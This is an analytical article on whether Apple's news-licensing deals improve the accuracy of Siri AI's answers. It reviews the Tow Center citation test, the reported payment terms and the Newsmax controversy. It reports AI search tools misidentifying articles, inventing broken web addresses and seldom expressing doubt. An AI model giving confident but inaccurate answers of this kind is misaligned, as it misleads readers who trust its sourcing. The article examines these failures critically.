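Outsiders could ask Siri AI the same kinds of questions instead of relying on these comparisons. The BBC/EBU toolkit, a guide published with the 2025 report, lists the errors to look for. One is the incorrect attribution of syndicated content, a risk with links like the one to a USA TODAY Co. article on Yahoo News. The original broadcasters could not rerun their study unchanged, because Siri AI works in only four of the study's 14 languages. Most of the broadcasters are also in the European Union, where they would have to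 run the test on a Mac or a Vision Pro.

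## Whether licensed reporting makes answers more accurate

Most of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues found in other assistants began with the search. Apple's publisher deals could prevent some errors of this kind in Siri AI by giving it more to search. Apple does not explain how better material becomes a better answer, but its claim depends on four premises:

1. The deals give Siri AI reliable reporting that it did not already have.
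2. Siri AI selects this reporting when a question calls for it.
3. The model restates the reporting without changing its meaning.
4. Siri AI uses the latest version of the story.

A licence directly affects only the first premise. It might help with the others indirectly, for example if publishers send their articles in a form that is easier to search, but those premises still depend on Apple's software.

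A deal corrects a particular answer only if all four premises hold. As an invented example, suppose Siri AI gets 20 of 100 news questions wrong, and partner articles it could not read before would correct ten of those answers. If it finds the right article for eight of the ten, restates seven of those eight correctly, and has the latest version of six of those seven, the number of wrong answers falls from 20 to 14. The deals could also cause new errors if Siri AI starts choosing a partner's article over a better one from elsewhere.

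### Whether Siri AI lacked this reporting before

Partners such as the BBC and the Associated Press publish much of their work on free websites. If those sites already allowed Apple's crawler, a deal adds little to what Siri AI can read. A deal with The Atlantic or The Washington Post could add more if it lets Siri AI use their paywalled articles.

An assistant that cannot read an article can often find the same facts elsewhere. Suzgun and colleagues took all their questions from BBC articles, but most of the chatbots got their correct answers from secondary sources. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and still answered about 90 percent correctly. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, more than any other chatbot, and scored 95 percent. Gemini 3 Flash cited it less often and scored slightly higher. The researchers think the citation rates partly reflect which companies obey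 the BBC's restrictions on AI crawlers.

This weakens the first premise for major stories that many outlets cover, but less so for local news and exclusives. If only The Indianapolis Star attends a city council meeting, no other site will have the facts until someone copies them, and the copy may contain mistakes. The deals therefore probably help most with local stories and paywalled articles, although nobody has tested this on Siri AI.

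### The Tow Center's test of AI search tools

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could find and link to publishers' articles. The *Columbia Journalism Review* published the results in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers chose 20 publishers, including some that had licensing deals with AI companies and others that were suing them. They picked ten articles at random from each publisher and copied a passage from each article.

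The researchers gave each passage to eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of Grok. The task was easy for an ordinary search engine, because the researchers used only passages for which Google listed the original article among its first three results.

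The tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 included invented or broken web addresses.

The results for individual publishers did not follow the deals closely:

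| Publisher | Relationship with the AI company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Deals with OpenAI and Perplexity | Among the most accurately identified publishers, though neither company's tools were right every time |
| San Francisco Chronicle | Its owner, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI | ChatGPT identified one article out of ten and gave no link to it |
| Texas Tribune | Deal with Perplexity | Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies of three articles out of ten |
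| National Geographic | No deal with Perplexity, and blocked its crawler | The free version of Perplexity identified all ten articles |

CJR concluded that a licensing deal did not guarantee accurate citation. The table supports this, but it does not show that deals have no effect. ChatGPT identified about a third of all the articles it was tested on. At that rate, a publisher would have at most one of its ten articles identified about 10% of the time. With 20 publishers in the test, the Chronicle's low score could easily be due to chance. CJR's article also does not compare the average score of the licensed publishers with that of the others.

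The test covered only the second premise and the links. An assistant asked how many people died in a ferry accident does not need to recognise a particular article, since it may find the right number in another one. The tools' high error rates therefore do not measure how often they answer news questions incorrectly.

According to CJR, licensing deals often give the AI company direct access to a publisher's articles, so it does not need to crawl the website. It would have been reasonable to expect better results for partners. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, told CJR that the AI companies intended to present partners' work accurately but had not promised 100 percent accuracy. He expected the products to keep improving. OpenAI said it had worked with partners on citation accuracy.

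The companies have since replaced their models, and no later published test seems to have compared licensed with unlicensed publishers. But the faults may persist. In the three answers Scire tested on November 30, 2026, Siri AI's only link to a named partner's work opened a copy on Yahoo News. Perplexity Pro had similarly cited copies of the Texas Tribune's articles.

### How a deal could improve wording and updates

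A licence does not change how a model writes. Apple's notification summaries were based on the BBC's own alerts when they produced the false statement "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", so access to reliable reporting did not prevent the error. A full article, however, would have given the model more context. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested rarely misread the right source, so the third premise probably holds for most simple questions, with or without a licence.

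Questions about breaking news are harder to answer accurately because the partners' archives add more old articles that the search can mistake for new ones. A question about this morning's ferry accident could bring up a story about a similar crash at the same pier in 2019.

A direct feed from the publisher could reduce this risk. When the newspaper changes the death toll from four to seven, its system could send Apple the new version at once, while a crawler would not pick up the change until its next visit. The newspaper could also use the feed to send the time of each change and to tell Apple to stop using a withdrawn article.

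A deal may also give the publisher a contact at Apple. If Siri AI misquoted The Guardian, an editor with that contact could probably get a faster response than a reader who uses the feedback tool. But Apple has not described a feed, an update schedule or a correction process for its partners, so these benefits are guesses about what the contracts contain.

In August 2026, Tom's Guide's *Apple's Siri news fix has a big Gen Z problem* argued that Apple needs sources with editors, corrections and "someone who actually takes the blame". This is a good reason to prefer professional reporting to viral posts, but a weaker reason to prefer licensed reporting to unlicensed reporting, since The New York Times, which Apple did not name as a partner, also has editors and corrections. Tom's Guide also warned that relying on a short list of established publishers could make Siri AI's answers accurate but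 "a day behind the conversation", because eyewitness videos and independent journalists sometimes have a story first.

In the long run, the money Apple pays publishers could matter more than the access it buys. Brookings, an American research institution, argues that AI systems depend on a continuous supply of good human work and will get worse if nobody can afford to produce it. If Apple pays enough to help keep a local newspaper open, Siri AI's answers about that town could be more accurate in five years, even if the payments change nothing now.

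### What Apple reportedly pays

The public accounts of Apple's payments rely on unnamed sources. In August 2026, *Apple Eyes 9-Figure Deals to Pay Publishers for AI Content* (Katz, 2026) relayed The Wall Street Journal's report that Apple had proposed to pay publishers when it used their content instead of guaranteeing them a fee. In November, The Information described the signed deals similarly and added that the money comes from a pool Apple has set aside.

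The size of the pool is less certain. The Journal wrote of "a possible nine-figure budget", according to PYMNTS's *Apple Discusses Paying Publishers to Improve Siri* (2026), which could mean from $100 million to just under $1 billion. Thesis9's *Why Is Apple Paying News Publishers for Siri AI?* (2026) found that Macworld put the budget at $100 million, citing The Information, while India Today put it at $100 million or more, citing the Journal. It is also unclear whether the money covers one year or a multiyear contract.

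India Today reported two further terms, which Thesis9 could not confirm with Apple or the publishers:

- A publisher can leave if the deal does not work for it financially.
- A publisher can refuse to let Apple train models on its stories and still appear in Siri AI's answers.

The second term, refusing training rights, would be a change for Apple, whose earlier deals with publishers included them, according to MacRumors. Refusing training should have little effect on answers about current events, but it may matter a great deal to publishers. CNN said the agreement fits its strategy of protecting its intellectual property, according to a Deadline report cited by Thesis9.

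Letting publishers leave easily would protect them but make Siri AI's sources less stable. Some publishers have left Apple News+, the subscription service Apple launched in 2019, because they were unhappy with the terms. If a newspaper left the Siri AI programme, answers that depended on its paywalled articles could get worse without any change to the model, and users might not know why.

### What counts as use

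None of these reports defines "use". Cult of Mac wrote in *Apple could spend big to give Siri AI better answers* that Apple would pay whenever content is "used or displayed". ICTbusiness wrote in *Apple Seeking to Pay for Long-Term Siri AI News Access* that publishers could earn money according to how often Siri "relies on or cites" their reporting. Both articles describe the August proposal second-hand, so their wording is a poor guide to the contracts, but taken literally, both descriptions would allow payment without a visible link.

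The definition could make a large difference. Suppose a user asks about the ferry accident, and the model receives five partner articles. The answer takes facts from two of them, Siri AI links to one, and the user does not tap the link.

| What Apple pays for | Articles that earn money | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each article the model receives | 5 | Three of the articles contributed nothing to the answer |
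| Each article that supplies a fact | 2 | If several articles give the same death toll, it is hard to tell which one the model used |
| Each article with a link in the answer | 1 | Apple could save money by showing fewer links |
| Each article the user opens | 0 | The better the answer, the less reason the user has to open an article |

Paying for links would be the easiest method for outsiders to check, because the links are visible. If Apple pays without requiring a link, a publisher can earn money from an answer that never mentions the publisher. The publisher might not mind, but the reader couldn't check the source.

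PYMNTS suggested that publishers could learn from usage-based payments how often an AI service relies on their work. That would be useful only if Apple shares detailed records with publishers. The Guardian could not tell from a monthly total which answers used its articles or whether Siri AI had quoted them correctly.

Paying publishers by use could also influence which sources Siri AI chooses, depending on how the pool works. If Apple divides a fixed sum among its partners, its total cost is the same whichever articles Siri AI uses, so Apple would have no financial reason to avoid partner articles. A publisher that accounts for 2 percent of all use would receive $2 million from a $100 million pool, whether Siri AI answered one billion questions or two billion.

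If Apple instead pays a set price for each use and the pool is only an upper limit, it would save money whenever Siri AI used a press release, or most other web pages, in place of a partner's report, because those pages are free. There is no evidence that Apple considers cost when it ranks sources, and doing so would undermine its reason for signing the deals. But outsiders cannot rule it out without knowing the terms.

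Publishers could earn more by writing many short articles that answer common questions, or by reporting stories that other outlets have already covered. Thesis9 notes that paying by use could favour large general-news brands over smaller or specialist titles. If specialist publishers earned too little and left, Siri AI would lose the reporting that is hardest to find elsewhere, which the deals should rely on most to improve accuracy.

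### The dispute over Newsmax

The first premise also requires the new reporting to be reliable, and critics have objected on those grounds to one partner, Newsmax, a conservative American cable channel and website. Darcy (2026) called Newsmax a "glaring outlier" on Apple's list in *Apple’s Rotten Source*, a newsletter published on the day of the announcement, and pointed out that Apple had promised more accurate answers. Darcy reported that the choice had outraged news executives, one of whom called Apple "rotten to the core", and that a former Apple executive had criticised it too.

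The best-documented complaint concerns Newsmax's coverage of the 2020 American presidential election. Newsmax broadcast false claims that voting machines had been used to steal votes from Donald Trump, and two voting technology companies, Dominion and Smartmatic, sued it for defamation. Newsmax settled both cases for about $100 million in total after judges had issued several rulings in the companies' favour, according to *Apple AI will promote far-right propaganda* (Crosby and Sims, 2026).

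Crosby and Sims also cite more general assessments of Newsmax. NewsGuard gives it 20 points out of 100 and calls it "unreliable", and Wikipedia's editors discourage citing it. Apple has set a standard for news sources elsewhere. It tells publishers that Apple News, its separate news app, is "not intended" for outlets that publish inaccuracies or ignore accepted journalistic standards, but that rule does not apply to Siri AI. Apple's announcement of the Siri AI deals does not explain how the company chose its partners.

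Newsmax's chief executive, Christopher Ruddy, defended the deal by saying that AI platforms should offer "a broad diversity of credible news sources and perspectives". Research gives some support to his point about perspectives. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google's AI search systems. About 9 percent were to news sources, and these leaned strongly towards liberal outlets. But a wider range of political views does not make an answer about a death toll or a court ruling more accurate, and Ruddy's statement does not address the criticisms of Newsmax's reliability. Apple could also have widened the range with conservative outlets with better records.

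Meta also licenses Newsmax's work. In July 2026, Newsmax (2026) announced that Meta could use its current and archived reporting to answer questions in Meta's apps. Political pressure may have influenced Apple's decision to license Newsmax. In February 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, in a letter that promoting or suppressing news articles because of their political viewpoint could break the law. Crosby and Sims present the letter as pressure from the Trump administration to promote right-wing media, but they do not show that it led to the Newsmax deal. Apple may have had ordinary commercial reasons.

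How much the deal affects accuracy depends on how Siri AI selects its sources. If Apple's crawler could already read Newsmax's website, the deal may add little, as with the BBC. It would matter more if Siri AI gave partners priority in its search results, which Apple has neither announced nor ruled out. Crosby and Sims's headline is a prediction, and neither their article nor Darcy's opening paragraphs describe a Siri AI answer that repeats a false claim from Newsmax.

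On the day of the announcement, Newsmax published an interview in which Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, accused the US Agency for International Development of money laundering. Crosby and Sims object that Newsmax did not explain that the government files behind the accusation contain no evidence of it. Siri AI could accurately report that Luna made the accusation and still mislead readers by omitting that the files don't support it. If it stated the accusation as fact without attributing it to Luna, the answer would also be unsupported, and a link to Newsmax might make it look well sourced.

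Apple might not learn of such a problem from its users. Yang found that the quality of the news sources made no significant difference to how satisfied people were with an answer, though low-credibility outlets rarely appeared among the citations.
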